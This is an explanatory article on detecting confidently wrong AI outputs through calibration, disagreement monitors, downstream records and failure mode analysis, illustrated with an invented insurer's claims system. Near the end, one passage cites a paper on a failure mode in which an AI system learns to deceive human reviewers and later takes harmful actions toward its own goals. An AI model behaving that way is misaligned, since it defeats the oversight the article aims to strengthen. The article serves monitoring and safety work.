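# Monitoring AI systems for confidently wrong behaviour: downstream signals and error injection

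## What it means to be confidently wrong, and why averages hide it

An AI system is confidently wrong when it gives an incorrect output with high confidence, so that nothing marks the output for review. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public offices use AI systems to classify documents, score applications or answer questions thousands of times a day, which is more than their staff could check. They therefore monitor these systems through summary figures such as average accuracy, error rates, response times and uptime. These figures show failures that stop the system or affect all of its work, but they can barely change when the errors fall on a small group of cases and the system otherwise runs as usual.

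Operators can look for errors of this kind in two main ways. They can monitor records created after someone uses an output, such as appeals, reversals and accounts that don't balance, or they can plant known errors and see whether anyone notices. Both ideas are older than current AI systems. Industrial statisticians have charted defects since the 1920s, and software engineers deliberately break parts of running services to see how the rest is affected.

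### The basic terms

The running example is an invented insurer whose AI system reads claim forms and decides whether to pay. Most decisions take effect before a person sees them.

An *output* is anything the system passes on for use, such as a label, a number, a paragraph or a decision. The invented system's decision to pay for a cracked windscreen is an output. *Confidence* is a number that expresses how likely the output is to be correct. Some systems compute it from internal scores, and a language model may just write a number when prompted for one. If the invented system rejects a claim with a confidence of 0.99, it estimates a 99% chance that the rejection is correct.

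*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of outputs that are correct. If the insurer collects 1,000 decisions made at confidence 0.90 and about 900 are correct, the system is well calibrated at that level; if only 700 are, it is overconfident. Calibration is separate from ranking: some clinical prediction models kept ranking patients correctly by risk while their calibration worsened.

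A *fault* is a lasting cause that produces many wrong outputs of one kind. A redesigned form is a fault if the system still looks for the accident date where the policy number now appears. Faults also arise in the infrastructure around a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded the responses of its Claude models. Users began to report degraded responses in August and early September 2025, and InfoQ (2025) noted that the problem first looked like normal variation in performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one of the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, and that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems.

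A *silent failure* is one in which the system keeps running and no alert fires, as when the invented system answers every claim on time but misreads the dates. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, give a real example from software that passes requests between applications and language models. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier one. Turns vanished from the conversation, yet every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because scores dropped on a separate test they happened to be running, which measured how well the model kept to its persona.

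A *slice* is a subset of cases, such as all claims on one version of a form. In machine learning, a *label* is the right answer attached to a case, and *label delay* is the time between an output and finding out whether it was correct. If the insurer wrongly rejects a claim in March and the claimant wins an appeal in June, the label delay is three months.

### Uncertain errors and confident errors

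Suppose the invented system misreads an amount obscured by a coffee stain and gives its decision a confidence of 0.55. This is below the insurer's threshold, so the decision goes to a claims handler, who corrects the amount in a few minutes. Now suppose the system misreads a cleanly printed form and rejects the claim with a confidence of 0.99. This is above the threshold, so the insurer sends the rejection letter without review. The first person who could notice the error is the claimant, who may not know the policy well enough to object.

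To catch an error at 0.99 by raising the threshold, the insurer would have to review everything at or below 0.99. That could easily be most of the day's work, and the system was meant to avoid that much review.

The threshold for "high" confidence is a convention. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) set it at a stated confidence of 80 out of 100 in an audit of the small language model that Apple ships on its devices. The model's stated confidence was near 99 whether it was right or wrong.

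### Why the average hardly moves

The invented insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 98 per cent right and 200 wrong. Fifty of the claims arrive on one version of one form, and the system normally gets one of those 50 wrong each day. When somebody changes the form's layout, the system keeps reading the old positions and gets 40 of the 50 wrong each day, at a stated confidence of 0.99.

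| Invented figures, per day | Decisions | Wrong before | Wrong after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changed form | 50 | 1 | 40 | 98% | 20% |
| All other claims | 9,950 | 199 | 199 | 98% | 98% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 200 | 239 | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Accuracy has fallen by 78 points for people who use that form, but the overall accuracy in the bottom row has fallen by only 0.4 points. Overall accuracy falls by the slice's share of all cases times the fall in accuracy inside the slice, which here is 0.005 × 78 points, or 0.39 points. Even if the system had got all 50 cases wrong, the overall figure would have fallen by only 0.49 points. Calibration measured over all claims dilutes the failure in the same way, since the gap between average confidence and average accuracy also moves by 0.39 points.

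If the insurer knew every evening which of the day's 10,000 decisions were wrong, it could probably still see the change. Provided errors occur independently, the daily error count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 (√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)), and a jump of 39 is nearly three times that. But the insurer learns the truth about most claims late or never, so, like many organisations, it has staff check a random sample of 200 claims a day.

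Before the layout change, the auditors should expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 errors a day, and afterwards 200 × 0.0239 = 4.78. The standard deviation of the daily count is about 2, so the increase is about 0.4 standard deviations. The probability of exactly five errors in a day is 16 per cent when the form is fine and 18 per cent when it is broken, so an auditor who finds five learns almost nothing about whether the form is broken. If the insurer sets an alarm at nine or more errors, it will get a false alarm about one day in 50 when the form is fine, and an alarm about one day in 19 when it is broken.

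The insurer needs about 8,500 audited claims, which takes six weeks, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift from the pooled audits at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. By then the form has produced nearly 1,700 wrong decisions. The calculation assumes that the error rate on all the other claims stays at exactly 2 per cent throughout, which it would not.

The audit collects evidence of the fault, but the total hides it. Each claim has a 2 per cent chance of selection, so on average 0.8 of the day's 40 wrong decisions land in the sample, or five or six a week. Normally the audit finds an error on this form once in 50 days. If the insurer sorted the audited claims by form version, the cluster would be hard to miss within a week or two. But the insurer has to think of sorting them that way, and must have stored the form version with each claim. Claims also differ by region, repair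 shop, policy type, scanner and app release, and by every combination of these, and an insurer that searches through all of them will find clusters that mean nothing. The auditors must also look at the original form, because if they check the decision only against the data that the system extracted, it will look sensible even though the date is wrong.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a set of measurements as blind to a failure if, while the system is failing, every measurement takes values indistinguishable from those of a healthy system. The blindness is "structural" if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and "incidental" if some function could but nobody has deployed it. The invented insurer's blindness is incidental, and Bajaj's remedy for this kind is to compute figures for each group of cases alongside the aggregate.

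### How many failures stay silent

Bajaj also tried to quantify the problem in *Evaluation Blindness*, using a dataset of 50 incidents. Bajaj chose 36 incidents with documented harm from public records (court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press). The other 14 are synthetic composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns in companies. Bajaj wrongly calls all 50 incidents real-world in the abstract, but calculates the frequency figures in the body from the 36 public ones.

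An incident counted as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Of the 36 incidents, 19 (53 per cent) were silent. In one of these, in March 2023, developers noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in another style. Posts on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began.

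The share of silent failures varies widely by type. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, since a crashed server produces error codes. Eight of 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, as were four of ten failures at the boundary between model and application and two of four cases in which the model's behaviour drifted. All five evaluation failures were also silent, but Bajaj treats that class as silent by definition. Excluding it, 14 of 31 failures were silent, or 45 per cent.

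Several things weaken the count. Bajaj alone labelled the incidents. A second annotator agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample, but received only the definitions of the failure classes, so the agreement is not evidence that the "silent" labels are reliable. The sources include the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software from 1999. The bibliography also has at least one error, listing another study of silent failures under the wrong title and authors.

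Selection bias matters more than any of these, and Bajaj concedes it. Incidents that reach courts and regulators are severe almost by definition, so the dataset has few minor ones, and it over-represents finance and law. Bajaj nonetheless denies that the 53 per cent is an artefact of the sources, because the infrastructure failures were classified as quickly detected, as one would expect. That gives some reassurance about the labels, but it does not show that the same share would hold among failures at large, because lawsuits rarely involve problems that an alert catches in ten minutes and cannot involve problems that nobody discovers.

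In organisations' own counts, the share of incidents that monitoring detects depends heavily on which incidents are included. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reviewed all 156 high-severity incidents that Microsoft logged for a language-model service between April and June 2025. Automated monitoring had detected about 74 per cent of them. Most were timeouts, crashes and server errors, which monitoring tools are designed to catch.

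*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies one personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on language models. Wu included an incident only if it had a silent phase, a period of failure in which all automated indicators stayed green, so all 22 incidents were silent by construction. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet people discovered about 70 per cent of the failures by reading the output and finding it odd. The silent phases lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu notes that the study omits any failure that was still silent when it ended.

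Nobody knows what share of AI failures is silent. The 53 per cent figure suggests that silent failures are common among the harmful ones that become public. None of the three datasets records how confident the system was. A silent failure need not involve confident errors, though a confident error that no one has planned for will usually be silent.

### Why deployed systems are hard to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, is the most systematic account of the practical obstacles. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in the spring of 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. It lists what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often monitoring fails,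 and the participants were already interested in the subject.

Many of the problems they reported match the invented insurer's. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth as a barrier to checking whether a system still works as intended. Quoting a paper by Dolin and colleagues, they say that correct answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation from it should trigger a review. They had trouble detecting gradual drift and paying to keep records long enough to show it.

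Practitioners also found it unclear what to measure and what anyone was supposed to do once an anomaly appeared. They worried about the "streetlight effect", or searching where data are plentiful. One participant said that the field relies on incident monitoring, and that incidents depend heavily on news coverage. This applies to any dataset of public incidents, including Bajaj's. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. They report repeated calls for guidance but don't prescribe a method.

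One way to monitor for confidently wrong behaviour has four steps. The operator first describes a particular error in advance, including the slice of cases it would affect, and then works out what records the error would leave once people or other systems had acted on it. Next, the operator builds an alarm on one of those records, with a normal level, a rule for when to sound it and a named person who must respond. Finally, the operator injects known errors and counts how many set off the alarm.

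## What the model's own confidence can and cannot reveal

An operator already has a confidence score for every output. These scores cost nothing extra and are available immediately, whereas appeals take months to show which decisions were wrong. Several methods use the scores, or comparisons between repeated answers, to estimate accuracy or raise an alarm. They work best when a change makes the model less certain, but the redesigned form in the hypothetical insurer example did not have that effect.

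### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers serves as its confidence. If the classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence over a batch of cases equals the share it gets right, apart from chance variation, so operators can estimate its accuracy without checking any of its decisions. For example, 100 decisions at 0.9 and 100 at 0.7 should include about 160 correct ones, or 80 per cent.

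Neural networks tend to produce confidence scores that are too high, so developers first correct them using cases with known answers. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on those cases. Suppose the invented system gives "pay" a raw score of 4 and "reject" a raw score of 0, which gives a confidence of 0.98 in paying. Dividing both raw scores by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88 without changing the decision.

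*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the error rate by counting low-confidence cases instead of averaging confidence scores. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases below it equals the share of errors among them. The share of new cases below that threshold is then the estimated error rate. If the invented system errs on 2 per cent of labelled claims, and the lowest 2 per cent of scores lie below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 5 per cent of scores in a later week are below 0.62, the estimated error rate for that week is 5 per cent. The labelled cases below the threshold need not be the ones the system got wrong, as long as their number equals the number of errors. On a range of benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those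 of earlier methods.

Applying a single correction to all of a model's confidence scores can make the overall performance estimate right but the estimates for each class worse, because a classifier trained mostly on one class tends to be overconfident when it predicts that class and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate correction for each class and combine several kinds of confidence score. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report cutting the estimation error by 43 per cent in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel of an image. They mainly studied changes in how images are acquired, such as different scanner settings in a hospital.

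Suppose the system gives a confidence of 0.99 to each of the 50 claims a day on the invented insurer's changed form. Averaging the scores gives an estimated accuracy of 99 per cent, and counting the scores above 0.62 gives 100 per cent, but the true accuracy is 20 per cent. If the scores were well calibrated before the redesign, they averaged about 98 per cent on this form, so the average rose by one point while the accuracy fell by 78. Separate corrections for payments and rejections would not help. The insurer would need a correction for the new version of the form, and could fit one only with checked claims from that version, which would already reveal the fault.

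### The assumption that broke

Averaging works only if, among current cases with a given score, the share of correct ones equals the score. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the method to safety classifiers, shows that the average is an unbiased estimate under this condition, and warns that a correction fitted on one period's labelled data may not hold after the traffic changes. If the insurer's scores were calibrated on the old form, 99 per cent of the decisions scored 0.99 were correct. The scores look the same on the changed form, but only 20 per cent of the decisions scored 0.99 are correct.

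Garg and colleagues proved that every method needs some assumption of this sort. Even an operator who knows everything about the old cases, their right answers and the new inputs cannot work out the accuracy on the new cases without an assumption that limits how the right answers now depend on the inputs. In their example, the proportions of two overlapping groups of inputs change. One possible explanation is that some inputs have become more common, while each input has the same chance of each answer as before. Another is that one answer has become more common, while the cases with that answer look the same as before. Both explanations fit the same unlabelled data but imply different error rates, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one must be wrong under the other.

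Suppose the insurer's system reads the policy number, which now sits in the date's old position, as a date before the policy began. The right decision is still clear from the printed page. In the extracted data, however, the relation between input and right answer has changed, because a claim with such a date used to deserve rejection and now usually deserves payment. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this kind of change as the blind spot of confidence monitoring, because the model may stay confident in predictions that have become wrong. It adds that verifying the calibration requires occasional labels, which brings back the label delay. An operator could instead train a second model to predict errors and test its estimates continuously, as in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), but without labels it is hard to confirm that the second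 model still works after the change.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

A language model's stated confidence may be uninformative from the start, unlike the insurer's confidence scores, which were informative until a form changed. Pandey and colleagues audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps, alongside Gemma, Llama and Ministral, three openly available models of similar size. The Apple model's stated confidence stayed near 99, and 68 per cent of its answers to factual questions were both confident and wrong.

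Pandey and colleagues measured how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Pandey and colleagues then tested whether the visible features of an answer can show that it is wrong. They collected 3,019 short answers that the Apple model had given with high confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A simple classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57. They consider 0.60 the minimum for a filter to be even marginally useful, and the upper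 confidence limits of both results are below that. Their AUROC for Gemma was 0.542, slightly lower than the Apple model's 0.548, although they claim that the Apple model's errors are harder to spot than those of any comparison model.

The audit also covered questions with a false premise, such as those asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. The Apple model gave a confident invented answer to 69 per cent of 110 such questions, while the comparison models did so for 7 to 26 per cent. The Apple model also refused 18 per cent of 310 harmless summarising tasks, while the comparison models refused none. Making the model more cautious overall would reduce the invented answers but increase the refusals.

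Pandey and colleagues next compared five signals that a developer could compute without access to the model's internals. Four need only one answer, and the fifth compares five answers to the same question.

| AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | Factual questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Balance of hedging and checking in the model's reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
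| That balance combined with stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length helped a little on maths, probably because harder problems take more steps, but not at all on factual questions. Only agreement among samples did well on both. Pandey and colleagues used this agreement in a wrapper, code that puts each question to the model five times with some randomness and withholds the answer if the results disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, the wrapper reduced the number of confidently invented answers from 57 to two. On 103 factual questions, accuracy was 43 per cent without the wrapper and 83 per cent among the answers it let through.

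The wrapper also reduced coverage, letting through only 29 of the 103 factual answers (28 per cent). Based on the percentages, about 24 of these were right and five wrong, and the wrapper withheld about 20 other right answers. This low coverage also makes the result on false premises less impressive, because a wrapper that withholds 72 per cent of answers to ordinary questions will withhold most answers to questions with false premises too.

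Five samples also take five times the computation, which drains a phone's battery and can slow the reply. A developer can run the samples in parallel or use the check only for high-stakes questions. Both test sets were small, and Pandey and colleagues tried the wrapper on one vendor's model at one tuned setting. They did not record which build of the model they tested, so the figures may not hold after an update.

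### Disagreement between models

Disagreement monitoring checks a batch of answers, whereas the wrapper checks one at a time. If several models fit the old data equally well but contradict each other on new data, some of them must be wrong there. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a version that needs neither labels nor the original training data once the model is in use.

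D3M starts when the developers train the model. They build an ordinary neural network, except that its last layer learns a range of plausible raw scores for each case instead of one fixed set. The deployed model predicts from the average over this range. Drawing different scores from the range gives alternative answers, similar to those that several slightly different models might give.

The developers then calibrate the method. They draw a batch of, say, 50 familiar cases, sample many alternative sets of answers, calculate the share of answers in each set that differ from the deployed model's, and keep the largest share. They repeat this with many batches to learn how large the maximum disagreement gets when nothing is wrong. Because only the last layer varies, the alternatives tend to agree with the deployed model, so Nguyen and colleagues flatten the probabilities and draw answers at random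 from the flattened probabilities.

In deployment, the operator repeats the calculation on each new batch. If the false-alarm rate is set at 10 per cent, the alarm sounds when the maximum disagreement reaches a level that only one in ten calibration batches reached.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where a change in the inputs was known to worsen the model's performance. They compared it with several methods, including Detectron, an earlier disagreement monitor that retrains models during deployment and so must keep the training data. The figures are the share of tests that triggered an alarm.

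| Dataset and cases per batch | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Heart disease, 20 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Heart disease, 50 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Everyday images, 10 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Everyday images, 20 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Everyday images, 50 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Tissue slides, 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides, 20 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Tissue slides, 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

D3M is competitive on the images and slides but erratic on the heart data. With 50 heart cases per batch, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs with different random seeds, so an operator who trained it once could get a good monitor or a poor one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and say D3M needs careful tuning.

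Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. Their project page reports that a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years and that D3M rarely raised an alarm, while methods that measure only changes in the inputs flagged those years heavily. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients over 85 to the test data, its performance fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew.

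The mathematical guarantees cover an idealised D3M that searches through every model that fits the training data well enough. For yes-or-no classification, its false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. If a harmful change pushes the maximum disagreement above its old level, a large enough batch will trigger the alarm with high probability. The practical version samples alternative models instead of searching for them, so it only approximates the idealised one.

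Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which a larger batch does not help. If the deployed model was badly trained, the alternatives may contradict it so much on familiar data that a harmful change does not raise the maximum. The alarm's detection rate is then at most on the order of its false-alarm rate.

The proofs assume that the rule linking inputs to right answers stays the same, but the redesigned form changes that rule in the insurer's extracted data. If the extraction step passes the same wrong date to every alternative last layer, they can all reject the same claims. The signal would also be diluted, because even if disagreement on the changed form jumped from 2 to 50 per cent, disagreement over all 10,000 daily claims would rise by only 0.24 percentage points. D3M also doesn't yet work for a language model that classifies cases by following a prompt, because D3M needs a last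 layer that the developers can train.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares each new input with the training data and flags those that don't resemble it. It would have raised false alarms on the hospital records, where the patients had changed but the model still worked.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it stops, whether or not the inputs look familiar. In the paper's experiments, excellent results at spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor caught errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and points out that the model usually gets some of its training data wrong too.

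Both kinds of mismatch could occur at the invented insurer. A new scanner might turn every page slightly grey, making all claims look unfamiliar although the system still decides them correctly. Before the redesign, the system was already making 200 errors a day on forms that resembled its training data. This kind of detector is well suited to catching the redesigned form if it examines the page image, where the layout is new. In the extracted data alone, the form would look like an ordinary policy with a plausible date.

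Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they closely resemble known ones. *Open-set recognition* is the task of classifying known types of object while rejecting types that were absent from training. The usual rule accepts an image if the classifier's confidence is high enough. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that this rule fails because confidence measures which known type fits best, and the scores for the known types must add up to one even if none of them fits.

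In one experiment, 50 aircraft variants were treated as known and another 50 as unknown. Among images of unknown variants to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, the scoring rule accepted 48.4 per cent as known with features from ResNet50, an older image network. With features from the stronger DINOv2, it accepted 86.9 per cent, although the share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and classified correctly rose from 10 to 50 per cent. With a different scoring rule, the share of high-confidence images of unknown variants accepted as known also rose, from 92.8 to 98.2 per cent.

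Chen and colleagues used default acceptance thresholds and did not hold the rejection rate for known aircraft equal, so part of the rise may come from how the thresholds were set. The results show that a network with better accuracy on known cases can also accept unknown ones more confidently, but two networks on one dataset are not enough to establish that stronger features generally have this effect.

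As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose checking whether the image lies close enough to the training examples of the type the classifier chose, and whether it fits the known data as a whole. When the methods were compared at the same rejection rate for known aircraft, this check reduced confident false acceptance to 0.071, compared with 0.326 for the plain confidence rule and 0.097 for the best existing method. But at that setting the system rejected 70 per cent of the known aircraft. The method also cannot separate an unknown type from a known one if their features overlap completely.

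### Errors that every sample and every model shares

Sampling and disagreement monitoring can catch an error only when at least one answer differs from the others. In the Apple audit, about five wrong factual answers passed the wrapper because the model's samples agreed on them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors. It counts an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples, drawn with some randomness, all mean the same thing. Taking a sixth or a sixteenth sample would not reveal these errors. The invented insurer's system would make this kind of error on the changed form, since every repeated reading would find the same digits in the same wrong place.

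Checking a model's answers against a different model's will miss the errors they share, and these can be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that when two were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Some pairs were closely related, such as two versions of Llama that matched on 97 per cent of their joint errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, matched on 99.87 per cent of theirs, and those joint errors covered about 22 per cent of all questions. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so using two better models may reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that a comparison misses.

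Voting among models does not solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always choose it.

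Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions without signs of a leak.

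Comparing two models' answers exposes fewer errors the more often the models fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answer. In an invented exam with four options per question, models A and B each get 10 per cent of the questions wrong. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, B would repeat about 3 per cent of A's errors, and disagreement would expose the other 97 per cent. If B instead fails on 60 per cent of the questions that A gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 87 per cent of those cases, it repeats about 52 per cent of A's errors, and disagreement exposes the other 48 per cent.

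*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two quantities in one measure. It pairs repeated answers from two models, then divides the number of pairs in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the invented exam, the result is about 2 per cent when errors are independent and 37 per cent when they are shared. An operator could calculate this on labelled cases, preferably for each slice separately, before relying on a second model as a check.

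A second model would help the insurer if it read the whole page itself and found the date by its printed heading. If it received the extracted data instead, it would repeat the error, even if its design were very different. The policy number in the customer database would also help, because the system did not get it from the form. Staff can search for confident errors before deployment and add such checks for the ones they find, but they first have to describe what could go wrong.

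## Describing the error before it happens

An error hypothesis is a description, written in advance, of one way the system could be confidently wrong and what would follow. It starts with a cause and ends with a record that somebody could check. The hypothetical insurer could have written the following one before anybody redesigned its claims form.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Cause | Somebody changes the form's layout, and the system keeps reading the old positions |
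| Cases affected | Claims on the new version of the form, about 50 a day |
| Output and confidence | The system reads the policy number as an accident date before the policy began, and rejects the claim at 0.99 |
| Action taken | The insurer sends a rejection letter without review |
| Consequence | People with valid claims don't get paid |
| Record that would show it | Appeals that claimants win, sorted by form version |
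| Delay | About three months from the letter to the result of the appeal |

Filling in the fields shows the staff what they need to do, which a hypothesis like "the system may misread some forms" would not. To sort appeals by form version, they must store the version with each claim. The insurer's usual check would miss the error, because claims handlers see only the claims below the confidence threshold and the system reports 0.99. At 40 wrong decisions a day, the insurer would make about 3,600 before the first claimants won their appeals, so the staff should also look for an earlier record, such as phone calls about the letters.

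Sometimes an operator cannot fill in the record field. If the invented system wrongly pays a claim, for example, the claimant has no reason to appeal. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes processes that eventually reveal their errors from those that may never do so. A bank learns about a missed card fraud when the customer complains, but a firm that screens web pages for advertisers may never learn that it passed a page of hate speech as harmless. An operator who cannot fill in the field has to create a record, for example by paying staff to check a sample of payments.

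### Failure mode and effects analysis

Aerospace and car engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list what could go wrong with a design. A *failure mode* is a way in which a part or a step can fail to do its job, such as a bearing that cracks. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The team breaks the system down into its functions, lists the ways each could fail, and works out the causes and effects of each failure, both local and system-wide. The team then rates how severe each failure mode is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, usually on scales from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives a *risk priority number*, which the team uses to decide where to act first.

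Confusingly, a high detectability rating means that the failure is hard to detect. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a scale used at a British radiotherapy centre, on which a failure with a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed scores 7. The invented insurer's team should score the misread form close to 10 until they find another record that would show the error. They might be inclined to score it low because handlers review doubtful claims, but the system doesn't treat these claims as doubtful.

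Multiplying the ratings is a poor way to rank failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. A failure with a severity of 3 and other ratings of 8 and 8 has the same product, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other ratings of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. At the radiotherapy centre, calling the wrong patient for treatment had the maximum severity of 10 but came 31st of 36 failure modes, because the team thought it rare and easy to catch. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend writing the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. This also suits an operator deciding what to monitor, since a severe failure that is hard to detect needs a monitor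 even if the team expects it to be rare.

Several recent works apply the method to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version called AI-FMEA, which links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. The causes include some outside the model, such as changes in the format of data from other software, unclear rules about whom to alert, and people's habit of trusting automated results. The signals correspond to the record field of an error hypothesis, but a team still has to add the delay.

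*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) analyses a more speculative failure mode, in which training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers and the AI system later takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the chance of detection as extremely low, because deception is by definition not obvious. An FMEA can record such a failure, but the rating alone doesn't help detect it.

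*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) takes a four-level severity scale from an American military safety standard and adapts it to systems of AI agents. The most serious level is for failures that compromise the whole process, after which automated work should stop. The next is for materially incorrect results, which a person must review before anyone relies on them. The misread claims would belong at this second level, but staff can apply the review rule only after something has flagged them.

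### How many failures such exercises foresee

Hospitals have compared their lists of failure modes with incidents that staff had already reported or that later came to light. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team of seven spent about 30 hours in total on a list of 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy. They then collected 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, and the list covered 25 of them (66 per cent). They cite a similar study by Yang and colleagues, in which the list covered 20 of 33 incidents (61 per cent). Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, and the teams had foreseen 13 of the 22 reported incidents that qualified for the comparison (59 per cent).

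These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Staff reported the incidents voluntarily, so the counts leave out failures that nobody noticed, which matter most here. Broad failure modes are also easy to match to incidents. The radiotherapy list had a single entry for a planner producing a plan that the machine could not deliver, although many different mistakes could lead to one. However, the incidents missing from the radiotherapy list were mostly minor and easy to detect, as were those missed in the study by Yang and colleagues. There seem to be no comparable counts for AI systems, and the hospital figures may not apply to software that changes every few weeks.

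The teams tended to miss omissions and delays. Seven of the nine incidents that Shebl's teams had not foreseen were doses that nobody gave. At the radiotherapy centre, the 13 unforeseen incidents included six delays, three problems with appointment times and two cases in which staff did not take a required image. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their discussions concentrated on wrong actions and neglected omitted ones. They suggest asking, for every step, what ensures that somebody performs it. An operator of an AI system can ask the same about each claim that should reach a handler and each message that should reach a customer.

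### Pre-mortems and past incidents

FMEA works forward from the parts of a system to the harm, while a *pre-mortem*, a technique from project planning, starts from the harm. The organiser tells the team to assume the project has already failed and asks how it happened. Each person writes down explanations alone, so that the first speaker doesn't steer everyone else, and the team then reads them all out and pools them.

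At the invented insurer, the organiser might announce that it is next June and the company has learned from a journalist that it wrongly rejected 3,000 valid claims. A claims handler might write that the marketing department redesigned a form without telling anyone. Somebody from the call centre might write that customers had complained for weeks, but the agents had no code for "wrong date" and filed the calls under "other". The call-centre explanation is especially useful because it concerns how complaints are recorded, which a team that thinks only about the model would probably overlook. Asking "how did it fail without anyone noticing?" rather than "how did it fail?" steers the answers towards confident errors.

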